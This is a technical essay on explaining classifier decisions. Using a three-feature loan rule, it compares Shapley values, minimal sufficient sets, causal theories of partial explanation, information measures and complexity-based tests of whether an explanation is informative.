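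### The formula and the loan rule

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. In a classifier the members are features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

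where n is the number of features and |S| is the size of S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

To use the formula, we have to choose what value the model receives in place of an absent feature. Suppose it receives 0, so that v({x1, x2}) is the output at (1, 1, 0). For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the terms for the guarantor, x2, are as follows.

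| Features already present | Weight | Change when x2 joins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 |
| x1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| x3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Her Shapley value is therefore 1/6. The deposit also gets 1/6, and income gets 2/3 because it completes the approval whenever it comes second or third in the order. The three values add up to 1, which is the difference between the output with every feature present and the output with none.

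The first row resembles a sufficiency test, since it shows whether the guarantor alone can produce an approval, and the last row is the but-for test. The guarantor fails both tests, and her whole score comes from the row where the applicant has an income but no deposit. Half of income's score of 2/3 comes from the last row.

These two end rows each have a weight of 1/n. Together they make up a tenth of the total weight with the 20 features of German-Credit, and less than a hundredth with the 222 features of the hospital data. A feature can therefore have a high Shapley value and fail both tests, which may be one reason SHAP's top features scored so low in the 2021 experiment.

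SHAP usually averages over the possible values of an absent feature instead of setting it to 0. If all eight contexts are equally likely, this gives income 11/24 and the other two features 1/12 each. Half of the guarantor's 1/12 now comes from the first row, where the change is her sufficiency score β minus the base rate.

There is slight evidence that people think of contribution in this way. Lundberg and Lee described three people who score 5, 4 and 0 and together earn the highest of their scores. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, so the second person gets credit although the group would have earned 5 without him. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, notes that Lundberg and Lee's graph implies that every participant in their study divided the money this way, but that they don't report how many people took part or what instructions they received.

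### Sets that are partly sufficient and partly necessary

Bharti and colleagues connect Shapley values to sets of features rather than single ones. Their baseline is the model's average output when every feature varies. A set is sufficient to within ε if fixing its features keeps the average output within ε of the actual output. It is necessary to within ε if varying its features, with all the others fixed, brings the average output within ε of the baseline. This necessity test differs from the but-for test because the remaining features must leave the average output close to what it would be if nothing were known about the input.

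Most sets miss both targets by some distance. Bharti and colleagues combine the two gaps and look for a small set that minimises

w × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − w) × (necessity gap)

where w runs from 0, for necessity alone, to 1, for sufficiency alone. In the loan rule at (1, 1, 1), the gaps are as follows.

| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
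| {x1, x2} | 0 | 0.125 |
| {x2, x3} | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 0 | 0 |

If the explanation may contain only one feature, income is the best choice whatever w is. The guarantor can be included only as a second feature, and the deposit would be an equally good second choice.

Bharti and colleagues prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if ε is small enough and the sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it. If the sets didn't overlap, one could vary the necessary set while keeping the whole sufficient set fixed, and the average output would have to be close to both the actual output and the baseline.

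To connect their result to Shapley values, they treat the chosen set as one player and all the other features as a second player. Two players can arrive in only two orders, so the set's Shapley value is the average of the sufficiency-like row and the necessity-like row. A set with a small combined gap at w = 1/2 must have a high value in this game. But the guarantor's 1/6 came from the rows in between, which this game doesn't have. If the guarantor is one player and income and deposit together are the other, with absent features set to 0, the guarantor's value is 0. The theorem therefore supports using Shapley values for well-chosen sets, but not the small scores that SHAP assigns to single features like the guarantor.

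In their experiments, the best set often changed as w moved from necessity to sufficiency. For a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans, the sufficient sets covered one or two of the bleeds but never all, while the necessary sets included at least part of each. Four existing methods, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, found sufficient regions in these scans but no small necessary ones. For a classifier that detects smiles, the sufficient set was just the mouth. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth, the new face still smiled, because the eyes and dimples still indicated a smile. The necessary set included the eyes and dimples as well as the mouth.

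Masking one of these necessary sets doesn't always change the label, though. In one brain scan, it lowered the model's output to about 0.64, its output for an average scan. If the classifier reports bleeding above 0.5, it would still have reported bleeding.

### Different rules with the same scores

Camburu invents simple models that rate how positive a review is, so she can compare explanations with the rules she wrote. One model gives a review 0.7 if it contains "nice", and 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice". A review with both words gets 0.7, and the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A reader can't tell from these values whether the model needed both words to reach 0.7 or only "nice". This model needed only "nice", but one that added 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would need both and have the same Shapley values.

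Another of Camburu's models rates the taste of a beer. It gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, with Shapley values of 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each of the other words. These are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the score, the same shares as in the loan rule, because here too the score requires one particular feature, "Tastes", and at least one of the other two.

A feature can have the same Shapley value under two rules that use it differently. If a second lender approves anyone who has an income, or who has both a guarantor and a deposit, the Shapley values at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under the first lender's rule, the guarantor secures the loan if the applicant loses her deposit, whereas under the second, the guarantor matters only if she loses her income and keeps her deposit. Averaging over absent features also gives the guarantor the same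 score under both rules, 1/12, although income's score falls from 11/24 under the first to 5/24 under the second.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) prove in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that the Shapley value is the same whether one counts the sets of features that guarantee a decision or the sets whose change can reverse it. The second lender's rule swaps those two lists of sets, so the Shapley values match for the two lenders.

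The 21-question lenders show the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an applicant answers "yes" to everything, and we calculate Shapley values for the chance of the decision she received, averaging over absent answers. Each answer gets 1/42 under both the majority rule and the parity rule, even though no single answer is necessary under the majority rule and every answer is necessary under the parity rule.

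A minimal sufficient set can also be incomplete, because it can omit features the model used. In Camburu's example, a review praises a beer's appearance and smell but criticises its taste. The model adds up the three opinions, and those about smell and taste cancel out. The minimal sufficient set therefore contains only the words about appearance, while the Shapley values also give weight to the words about smell and taste. Camburu suggests that people may need both kinds of explanation for a complete picture.

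### Irrelevant features with high scores

The four-feature tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game* outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) it outputs 0. Changing x2, x3 or x4 alone would flip the output, and fixing all three at 0 guarantees an output of 0. x1 is irrelevant because it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Yet its Shapley value, calculated by averaging over absent features, is 0.1719, while each of the other three gets −0.1198.

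Averaging causes this. The output is 1 for three of the sixteen possible inputs, and all three have x1 = 0, so learning that x1 is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive score means that x1 = 0 made an output of 1 more likely, although the actual output was 0. A reader who notices the sign could therefore avoid the mistake, but one who ranks features by the size of their scores would put x1 first.

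The paper rejects this defence, partly because an irrelevant feature can also outrank a relevant one with the same sign. This happens in 12% of the 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four variables, or 62% if the signs may differ. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because they count a function even if only one of its sixteen inputs is affected. As a share of inputs, the figures are about 1% and 10%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of variables.

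In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also checked classifiers they had not designed for the purpose. In two published decision trees, some irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs in one and 82 of 486 in the other. In five further classifiers built from public datasets, this happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of inputs.

Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections in the same paper. One is that SHAP can use a baseline instead of averages, and they reply that they found even more problems in their first experiments with baselines. The more basic objection is that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets measure different things, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they can't see what a score could mean if it ranks a feature with no role in keeping or changing the decision above one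 with a decisive role. They also quote a 2010 paper that justified Shapley values on the grounds that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

That promise holds for influence on the model but not for influence on this decision. The formula gives 0 to a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is present. In the tree, x1 can change the output, for example at (0, 1, 0, 0), so the model does use it. The objection therefore successfully defends the mathematics, but a person who asks why she received a particular decision usually wants to know what influenced that decision, and for her the ranking is misleading.

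A score of 0 can mislead as well. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model that predicts a number from two yes-or-no features. When x1 is 1, it predicts 1. When x1 is 0, it predicts 1.5 or −0.5, depending on x2. At (1, 1), the value of x1 guarantees the prediction by itself, and changing it changes the prediction. But the Shapley value of x1 is 0, while that of x2 is 1/4. Adding x1 first raises the average prediction by 1/4 and adding it last lowers it by 1/4, so the two contributions cancel.

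By 2024 two of the main critics had narrowed their objection. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of v(S), not to the Shapley formula. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the decision and to 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. In the four-feature tree, x1 scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each. In the loan rule, the guarantor's score stays at 1/6 because 0 is the least favourable value for an approval. Any set that secures the loan when all other features are 0 therefore secures it whatever their values.

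The new scores are NP-hard to calculate even for some classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. Létoffé and colleagues also tried a change that takes less computation, running SHAP on whether the decision stays the same instead of on the class number. Across six small trees with 112 possible inputs, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. This change makes no real difference for classifiers with only two outputs, so the four-feature tree would still have its problem.

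### Scores built from all the minimal sufficient sets

One can also score a feature by all the minimal sufficient sets that contain it. Biradar, Izza and colleagues propose three such scores in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2024). The Holler-Packel index is the number of minimal sufficient sets containing the feature. The Deegan-Packel index weights each of those sets by 1 divided by its size and adds up the weights. The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set. Despite its name, it differs from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which uses the smallest actual cause.

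All three give 0 to any feature outside the minimal sufficient sets. The scores of x1, x2 and x3 at (1, 1, 1) for the two lenders are as follows.

| Score | Income and (guarantor or deposit) | Income or (guarantor and deposit) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, absent features set to 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Holler-Packel index | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Deegan-Packel index | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
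| Responsibility index | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The Deegan-Packel index can't distinguish the lenders either. The responsibility index can, but under the first rule it gives the guarantor the same score as income, even though income was necessary for the decision. Each method gives the guarantor the same score under both rules, so a reader who sees only that score can't tell which lender produced it.

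Biradar and colleagues tested their three new scores on classifiers that other researchers had designed to fool LIME and SHAP. One predicts criminal defendants' risk scores using only race on realistic cases, but switches to harmless features on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP often generate. LIME never ranked race among its top three features on the version designed to fool it, while SHAP ranked race first in 42% of cases on its version. The new scores ranked race first in 84% to 95% of cases. However, the rankings allowed ties, and one of the three scores, the responsibility index, also ranked each harmless feature first in about 60% of cases.

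This is good evidence that the new scores resist a particular kind of deception, but it does not show that they inform people better about ordinary classifiers. Computing the scores also requires a list of all the minimal sufficient sets, which can be very long, as in the majority vote.

### What a reader can infer from a score of 1/6

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her guarantor has a Shapley value of 1/6, and she knows that there are three features, that absent ones count as 0 and that no feature ever hurts an application. None of the terms in the formula can then be negative, and each end row has a weight of 1/3, so any feature that was necessary, or sufficient by itself, would score at least 1/3. The applicant can therefore conclude that the guarantor was neither. Because the score is above 0, she can also conclude that the guarantor would have been decisive if her application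 had lacked some of its other features.

The inference doesn't work in reverse. In the majority vote, each of the 15 "yes" answers gets 1/15, which is more than 1/21, although none is necessary or sufficient.

An ordinary SHAP score supports much less. In the count of four-variable functions, about three quarters of the inputs had at least one irrelevant feature with a nonzero score. So a small positive score shows only that the feature raised the model's average output in at least some of the orders, not that it could have made any difference to this applicant's decision.

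Even under the favourable assumptions, she can't work out from the 1/6 whether to keep the guarantor if she loses her deposit. For that she needs to know which features the guarantor can replace and which the guarantor has to be combined with.

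## How causal theories grade a partial explanation

An explanation that names only the guarantor gives part of the reason for the approval. Philosophers of science debated such partial explanations decades before there were classifiers to explain, and several held that they can still explain something. Later writers on causation tried to measure how much they explain.

### Explanations with parts missing

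Carl Hempel held that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in advance could have predicted the event from it. Citing the guarantor falls well short of this standard, because applicants with a guarantor get the loan only half the time. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel called an explanation partial if it meets the standard only for a less specific description of the event. One of his examples came from Freud, who had written an October date among his notes for September and attributed the slip to his impatience to see a patient who was due in October. Hempel replied that such a wish might lead us to expect some slip that expressed it, but not this particular one.

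A partial explanation in Hempel's sense is therefore still sufficient for a less specific version of the outcome. If a lender offers loans at several interest rates, features that guarantee a loan but not its rate partly explain an offer at 8%. But the loan rule has only two outputs, so there is no less specific version of approval that having a guarantor could be sufficient for.

In 1981, Peter Railton allowed much more. He imagined an ideal explanatory text for each event, which would set out everything that led to it and the laws involved. Nobody writes such a text in full. People explain an event by giving more or less information about some part of the text. For an approval under the loan rule, the text contains only the rule and the applicant's three features, and "she had a guarantor" gives one of those features.

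David Lewis similarly held that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history", a thesis that Halpern and Pearl quote. He counted an explanation that gave very little information, or only information the listener already had, as a poor explanation but still an explanation. On this view, the guarantor helps explain the approval if the guarantor is part of its causal history. Lewis's account of causes starts from counterfactual dependence, which gives awkward answers when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Halpern and Pearl consider his thesis compatible with their theory, but they use their own definition of a cause to avoid the problems with his.

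### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl judge an explanation against the contexts that the person asking still considers possible. The outcome must have occurred in all of them. The explanation must be true in some and false in others, so that the person learns something from it. Wherever it is true, it must have been a cause of the outcome, and no smaller part of it may meet that condition. The theory covers causes of any kind, not just the features of a classifier.

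Suppose a bank employee knows the loan rule and hears that someone got a loan, but has not seen the form. Three contexts remain possible: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The applicant has a steady income in all three, so telling the employee about the income explains nothing, although income has the highest possible necessity score. "She had a guarantor" is true in only two of the three contexts. Under the original definition of an actual cause, which allows for backups, the guarantor was a cause in both. The guarantor is therefore a complete explanation for this listener, although SHAP ranks it below income.

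An explanation also needs to include the rule if the listener doesn't know it. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer learns why he is ill by hearing about his job, while someone who already knows about his job learns why by hearing what asbestos does.

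They treat a case from Michael Scriven in the same way. Paresis develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and most of them never get it. A doctor who knows this can infer syphilis from a patient's paresis and needs no explanation. For someone who doesn't know the connection, learning about it and about the patient's syphilis explains the paresis. This explanation fails Hempel's standard, because nobody could have predicted the paresis with any confidence. In the terms used for classifiers, syphilis is necessary for paresis but has a very low β.

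### Why oxygen hardly explains a fire

Many explanations meet the causal condition in most contexts but not in all. Someone who sees that Victoria is tanned may hear that she has been on holiday in the Canary Islands. Perhaps the weather there was bad and she got her tan at a salon. If the chance of sunshine is 0.9, given that she went and came back tanned, then Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. In general,

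goodness = Pr( the fact was a cause | the fact is true and the outcome occurred )

Adding "and it was sunny" makes the explanation complete and raises its goodness to 1.

A partial explanation can have high goodness but convey very little, as Halpern and Pearl show with a forest fire. Someone who is certain that there was oxygen in the air learns nothing from hearing about it. But if she thinks there is a remote possibility that another gas fed the fire, she does learn something from hearing "there was oxygen." It is then a very good partial explanation, because oxygen was a cause of nearly every fire she considers possible.

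To capture what is wrong with it, Halpern and Pearl add a second measure that goes back to what the person believed before she knew about the fire:

explanatory power = Pr( the outcome occurs and the fact is a cause of it | the fact is true )

If the forest burns on one day in 1,000, the explanatory power of oxygen is about 0.001. If a dropped match burns the forest down nine times in ten, the match's explanatory power is about 0.9. Gärdenfors had measured explanatory power by how likely a fact makes the outcome, whether or not it was a cause. By his measure, a falling barometer explains the rain very well, whereas Halpern and Pearl's version gives the barometer 0.

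In the loan rule, the guarantor has a goodness of 1 and an explanatory power of 0.5, which is also her β. A box that the rule ignores gets 0 on both measures. Its β is still 0.375, because β also counts approvals in which the box played no part. The guarantor's goodness of 1 depends on a definition of cause that allows for backups, and would be 0.5 under the but-for test.

The measures often conflict. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" has a higher goodness than the holiday alone, but it is less likely to be true. Explanations with more power also tend to be more specific and so less probable. Halpern and Pearl say they have no method for trading off these qualities.

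The scores also depend on the choice of variables. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a television has sound but no picture. The usual cause is a faulty picture tube, but sometimes the picture disappears for unknown reasons, so the faulty tube is only a good partial explanation. Adding a variable for the unknown cause makes a complete explanation available, even though nobody has learned anything new about televisions. Halpern and Pearl compare adding such a variable to introducing gods to explain puzzling events.

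### A pixel that explains "no tumour"

Halpern's later definition, which Chockler and Halpern apply to image classifiers, replaces the single number with a pair, (α, β). The explanation must contain part of an actual cause in at least a fraction α of the contexts where the explanation and the outcome both hold. Setting the features to the values the explanation names must produce the outcome in at least a fraction β of all contexts. No smaller part of the explanation may meet both thresholds. Since this α also counts causes that had a backup, the guarantor's goodness is (1, 0.5).

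A feature can have a high β even when it has little to do with the outcome. Chockler and Halpern construct a classifier whose label depends almost entirely on whether an even number of the pixels after the first are 0, which is true of 90% of images. The first pixel matters only when none of the others is 0. Its β is 0.9, but with 20 other pixels it is part of a cause in only one in 524,288 of the relevant contexts. They admit the example is contrived.

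Their more realistic example is a classifier that looks for tumours in brain scans. It correctly labels one patient's scan "no tumour". One pixel in that scan has a different value in another patient's scan, where it helped to explain the label "tumour". Tumours are rare, so nearly every scan that shares the pixel's value in the first scan also gets the label "no tumour", and β is high. Changing the pixel together with the others that made up the tumour in the second scan would typically change the label, so α is high too. Yet this one pixel gives no reason to believe that the first patient has no tumour.

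Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but change the contexts from scans of the general population to scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour. If 1 in 1,000 people in the general population had a tumour, the pixel's β would be about 0.999, and it would fall to about 0.7 if 3 in 10 of these patients had one. They also require both scores to be very close to 1, so the explanation has to cover all the likely tumour sites. A radiologist who knows the minimum size of a tumour could meet this requirement with a net of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

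The change of contexts lowers β but doesn't affect α. The pixel's α is high because of the clause that lets a feature count as part of a cause when other features would have to change with it, and the same clause helps the guarantor. A but-for test would exclude the pixel, since changing it alone would hardly ever produce a tumour, but it would also exclude the guarantor at (1, 1, 1).

Comparing β with the base rate distinguishes the two more directly. Fixing the pixel leaves the rate of "no tumour" almost unchanged in both groups of patients, while fixing the guarantor raises the approval rate from 0.375 to 0.5. Gärdenfors's measure of explanatory power used this difference. The measure's main fault is that it doesn't distinguish correlation from causation, but this matters much less for a classifier whose features anyone can set independently.

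### Causes that seldom produce their effects

If an outcome is extremely rare, a fact can make it far more likely and still leave it improbable. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, study how to explain events such as natural disasters, stock market crashes and technical failures. Their results concern causes in general rather than classifiers. They use a score that compares the probability of the outcome y when someone brings about the cause x with its ordinary probability:

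explanation score = 1 − log P( y | x ← 1 ) / log P( y )

A cause scores 1 if it guarantees the outcome and 0 if it leaves the outcome's probability unchanged. Suppose a system ordinarily fails with a probability of one in a trillion, and a fault raises this to one in a hundred. The fault raises the probability by ten of the twelve powers of ten between its ordinary value and certainty, so it scores 5/6. Yet its probability of sufficiency, in Pearl's sense, is only about 1/100.

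Haghighat and Janzing don't count this against the explanation. Pearl's probability of sufficiency asks what the fault would do in a system that had neither the fault nor the failure, whereas they want to explain a case in which both occurred. In such a case, the fault was almost certainly necessary. The failure would have been so unlikely without it that the chance of its happening anyway is at most one in ten billion. They prove a general bound,

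probability of necessity ≥ 1 − P(y)^(explanation score)

which holds if the cause never makes the outcome less likely and nothing else influences both. Even a low score can imply a good deal. For an outcome seen once in about 148 cases, a cause that scores only 0.2 has at least a 63% chance of having been necessary.

The bound is much weaker for common outcomes. In the loan rule, the guarantor's explanation score is 0.29, which implies a probability of necessity of at least 0.25, but the actual probability is 0.5. The argument might apply to a classifier that flags one transaction in a million as fraud, but it is of little use for ordinary loan decisions.

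How strong a cause looks also depends on the scale. Haghighat and Janzing describe an outcome that requires two independent events, one with a probability of one in a billion and the other with a probability of one in ten. The rarer event scores 0.9 on their logarithmic scale, about 0.1 on a scale based on the ordinary difference in probability, and about 0.55 as a Shapley value. They prefer the logarithmic scale because they think a much rarer factor deserves much more of the attention. The 0.1 is more useful for estimating how often the outcome will follow the rare event.

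### The credit score that nobody checked

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probability of necessity can miss what happened in a particular case. In its example, an imaginary bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without looking at it. Neither feature passes the but-for test, although the bank clearly rejected her because she is a woman.

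They then make the bank's procedure partly random. It now checks 20% of women and 90% of men, approves 5% of the men who fail the check, and rejects 10% of the women who pass. For Alice, the probability of necessity is 0.045 for her gender and 0.18 for her credit, so the higher value goes to the credit score, which nobody looked at. Adding sufficiency doesn't correct this ranking, because both features have a probability of sufficiency of 1, and the joint probability of necessity and sufficiency is again 0.045 for gender and 0.18 for credit.

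Urbaniak and colleagues solve the problem by holding fixed part of what actually happened, in this case that Alice never failed a credit check. If her gender changes while that stays true, she gets the loan, but changing her credit still makes no difference. Their method tests both necessity and sufficiency, sometimes holding such intermediate facts fixed and sometimes not, and averages the results. It ranks Alice's gender above her credit, but the order reverses if no facts are held fixed.

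This is less relevant to classifiers than the example suggests. In the version without chance, the bank approves exactly the applicants who are male and have good credit, so the two features have the same role in the relation between input and output. Nobody could tell from the decisions alone that gender comes first. The difference lies in an intermediate step, the credit check, which someone who can only submit forms and observe the decisions cannot hold fixed. The method needs a causal model of the procedure. A bank may have one for its own lending process, but an applicant testing its classifier from outside does not.

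Haghighat and Janzing deliberately leave such facts about the single case out of their score. In one of their examples, an outcome requires both a fairly rare event and a much rarer one. If the first happens once in 100 cases and the second once in a million, the first scores only 0.25, even though the outcome could not have occurred without it. They accept this because the first event makes no difference in nearly all other cases, and they want explanations that generalise and that other people can test. Urbaniak and colleagues instead want to explain what happened to Alice in particular. An engineer trying to prevent the next failure has reason to prefer Haghighat and Janzing's approach, while a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has reason to want their own case explained.

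### Whether any score is too low

Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, state the idea of a threshold most explicitly. They call a fact an α-partial explanation if its goodness is at least α, which here is a level the user chooses, not the necessity score. But they count a fact as a partial explanation if its goodness is above 0. They also call goodness "explanatory power", so oxygen has nearly the highest possible power to explain a fire by their definition and almost none by Halpern and Pearl's. A threshold taken from one paper could therefore have the opposite effect in the other.

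Urbaniak and colleagues also treat zero as the important boundary. They prove that, under certain conditions, their score is positive exactly when the feature is an actual cause, and they expect positive scores to vary widely. For example, someone might drop a lit match beside a fuel pump, or two hundred feet away, where it ignites the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the pumps. A yes-or-no definition counts the match as a cause of the fire in both cases. Their score for the match can be much lower in the second case, depending on how the user weights unlikely circumstances. Because they estimate the score by sampling, an estimate of zero may also mean that the sample missed a rare dependence.

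Haghighat and Janzing come closest to naming a cut-off. In an example with two continuous quantities, they would reject the statement that one is large because the other is large if the explanation score is far below 50%. A score of 20% would fail, though by their own bound such a cause may well have been necessary in that case. Their cut-off is reasonable for a claim about many cases, but a score below it can't show that the explanation is worthless in a particular case.

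Chockler and Halpern ask for α and β very close to 1 to rule out a tumour, but later recommend a small β. Lowering β makes the definition return fewer regions, much as a radiologist might discuss only the most suspicious ones with a colleague. Both choices are sensible, because a patient who wants assurance that she has no tumour needs every likely site covered, while the colleague doesn't.

Raising the threshold β can exclude a feature and then bring it back. Under Halpern's definition, with α set to 1, income, the guarantor and the deposit can each explain an approval alone if β is 0.5. If β is 0.75, only income can. If β is 1, the explanation must combine income with either the guarantor or the deposit. A user who discarded the guarantor because it failed at 0.75 would lose part of an explanation that guarantees the decision.

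The theories therefore support rejecting an explanation if its features were not part of a cause in any context the listener considers possible, or if it tells the listener nothing new. They give no reason to reject every explanation that scores below some higher threshold. Passing these two tests doesn't make an explanation useful, as the oxygen and single-pixel examples show. Citing the guarantor is also less likely to tell the applicant something new than it was to tell the bank employee, because she filled in the form herself and already knows she had one. She doesn't know the rule, so an explanation can inform her only by telling her something about it.

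## Whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be

An explanation of the applicant's own loan decision can inform her only about the model. A broker who has seen part of her form and is trying to guess the decision could also learn about the decision from it. These two kinds of information need different measures, and a feature can provide one without the other.

### Information about the output

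Information theory measures in bits how far a fact raises the probability of an output:

information = log2( P(output | named features) / P(output) )

A fact that doubles the probability of the decision gives one bit of information, and a fact that leaves it unchanged gives none. In the majority vote among 21 answers, approval starts at 50%, so a fact that guarantees it gives 1 bit. Knowing one "yes" answer gives 0.23 bits, knowing five gives 0.84 and knowing seven gives 0.96. Eleven guarantee approval, but the last four of these add only 0.04 bits. Under the parity rule, the first 20 answers give no information and the 21st gives the full bit, although every answer is necessary.

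In the loan rule, 3/8 of the contexts lead to approval, so becoming certain of approval takes 1.42 bits. Income provides 1 bit, the guarantor provides 0.42, and together they provide all 1.42. The guarantor and the deposit together provide only 0.42 bits, because once an applicant has one, adding the other doesn't make approval more likely.

Unlike β, this measure takes the base rate into account, so the single pixel in Chockler and Halpern's brain scan gives almost 0 bits. The measure can also be negative, as when one "no" in the majority vote gives −0.28 bits towards approval. Haghighat and Janzing's explanation score divides this measure by the number of bits available. The guarantor gives 0.42 of 1.42 bits, so its score is 0.29.

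The broker can use these bits only if he knows how often applicants with a guarantor get the loan. If he knows nothing about the lender, "she had a guarantor" doesn't help him guess.

### Counting the rules that remain

A form with three yes-or-no boxes can be filled in eight ways, and a lender could accept or refuse each of them, which makes 256 possible rules. An applicant who ticked all three boxes and got the loan can rule out the half that would have refused her. Suppose she considers the other 128 equally plausible. The table shows how many are left if she then learns one of the following facts about the rule.

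| What she learns | Rules left | Bits about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income was necessary | 64 | 1 |
| Income and the guarantor were sufficient together | 64 | 1 |
| The guarantor was not necessary | 64 | 1 |
| The guarantor was neither necessary nor sufficient | 56 | 1.19 |
| The guarantor's Shapley value is 1/6 | 24 | 2.42 |
| All three Shapley values | 6 | 4.42 |

She learns slightly more about the rule from hearing that the guarantor was neither necessary nor sufficient than from hearing that income was necessary. The Shapley values exclude even more rules, provided she knows the bank set absent features to 0. If she also assumes that ticking a box never hurts an application, she starts with only 19 rules, and the three Shapley values exclude 17 of them. The remaining two are the rules of the lenders compared in the section on Shapley values.

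Real forms are much larger. With 20 boxes there are over a million ways to fill in the form, and the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. A few thousand tests of the classifier could not identify which rule it uses, but they may be enough to answer a narrower question. For example, there are 1,140 ways to choose the three features that matter most out of 20, so identifying the right three takes about 10.2 bits of information. A test that returns only "approve" or "refuse" gives at most 1 bit, so an explanation method needs at least 11 tests.

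*The Query Channel* (2026) develops this idea for methods that mask parts of the input, treating each test as a message sent over a noisy channel. If the tests deliver less information than the explanation requires, some error is unavoidable. The paper also identifies cases where the tests deliver enough information but standard fitting methods still pick the wrong features.

### A test based on complexity

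Counting the possible rules doesn't work when a feature such as income can take any value, because infinitely many rules remain before and after any explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) instead use a four-step test that compares the complexity of the set of rules possible before the explanation with that of the set possible after it.

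1. Take the class of functions that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep those that give the same output as the model for the input in question.
3. Of these, keep those that would also have received the same explanation.
4. Check whether the functions left after step 3 are less complex, as a set, than those left after step 2. If so, the explanation is informative.

An explanation that excludes at least one function in step 3 is "non-trivial", which is a weaker property. Repeating the model's output doesn't exclude any function, and neither does a plausible story that someone invents without looking at the model. Because the repeated output is still perfectly faithful to the model, Günther and colleagues argue that faithfulness isn't enough. They contrast their test with earlier work such as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta,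 Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022), which measures faithfulness by consistency and sufficiency.

For complexity they use a standard measure from learning theory, Rademacher complexity, which tests how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n random inputs and toss a coin for each to label it +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set that agrees best with those labels, and average its agreement over many repetitions:

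R_n = average of [ the highest value, over all f in the set, of (σ1·f(x1) + … + σn·f(xn)) / n ]

Here σ1 to σn are the random labels. A set of functions with outputs +1 and −1 scores 1 if it can fit any labels. A single function agrees with random labels half the time, so it scores 0.

In the loan form example with n = 1, the 128 rules possible before any explanation all approve (1, 1, 1), but they disagree on each of the other seven inputs. For those seven, at least one rule matches the coin however it lands, so the complexity is 7/8. If the applicant learns that the guarantor was not necessary, she knows that the lender also approves (1, 0, 1). The complexity falls to 6/8, so this fact is informative.

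If she learns only that the guarantor was not sufficient, 16 of the 128 rules drop out, but the complexity stays at 7/8 and starts to fall only when n reaches 3. All three Shapley values together leave 6 rules and lower the complexity to 6/8 at n = 1. The single fact about the guarantor that leaves 64 rules lowers it just as far. The test therefore detects whether an explanation carries information, but not how much. Günther and colleagues call measuring the amount the obvious next step.

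### When explanations pass

Günther and colleagues prove that the result depends on what the reader already knows about the model. In the table, "gradient" means how steeply the output changes with each feature at the input, which is close to what LIME estimates. A plain counterfactual is not necessarily the closest one.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
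|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limits on its steepness and on how fast the steepness changes |
| Plain counterfactual | any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |

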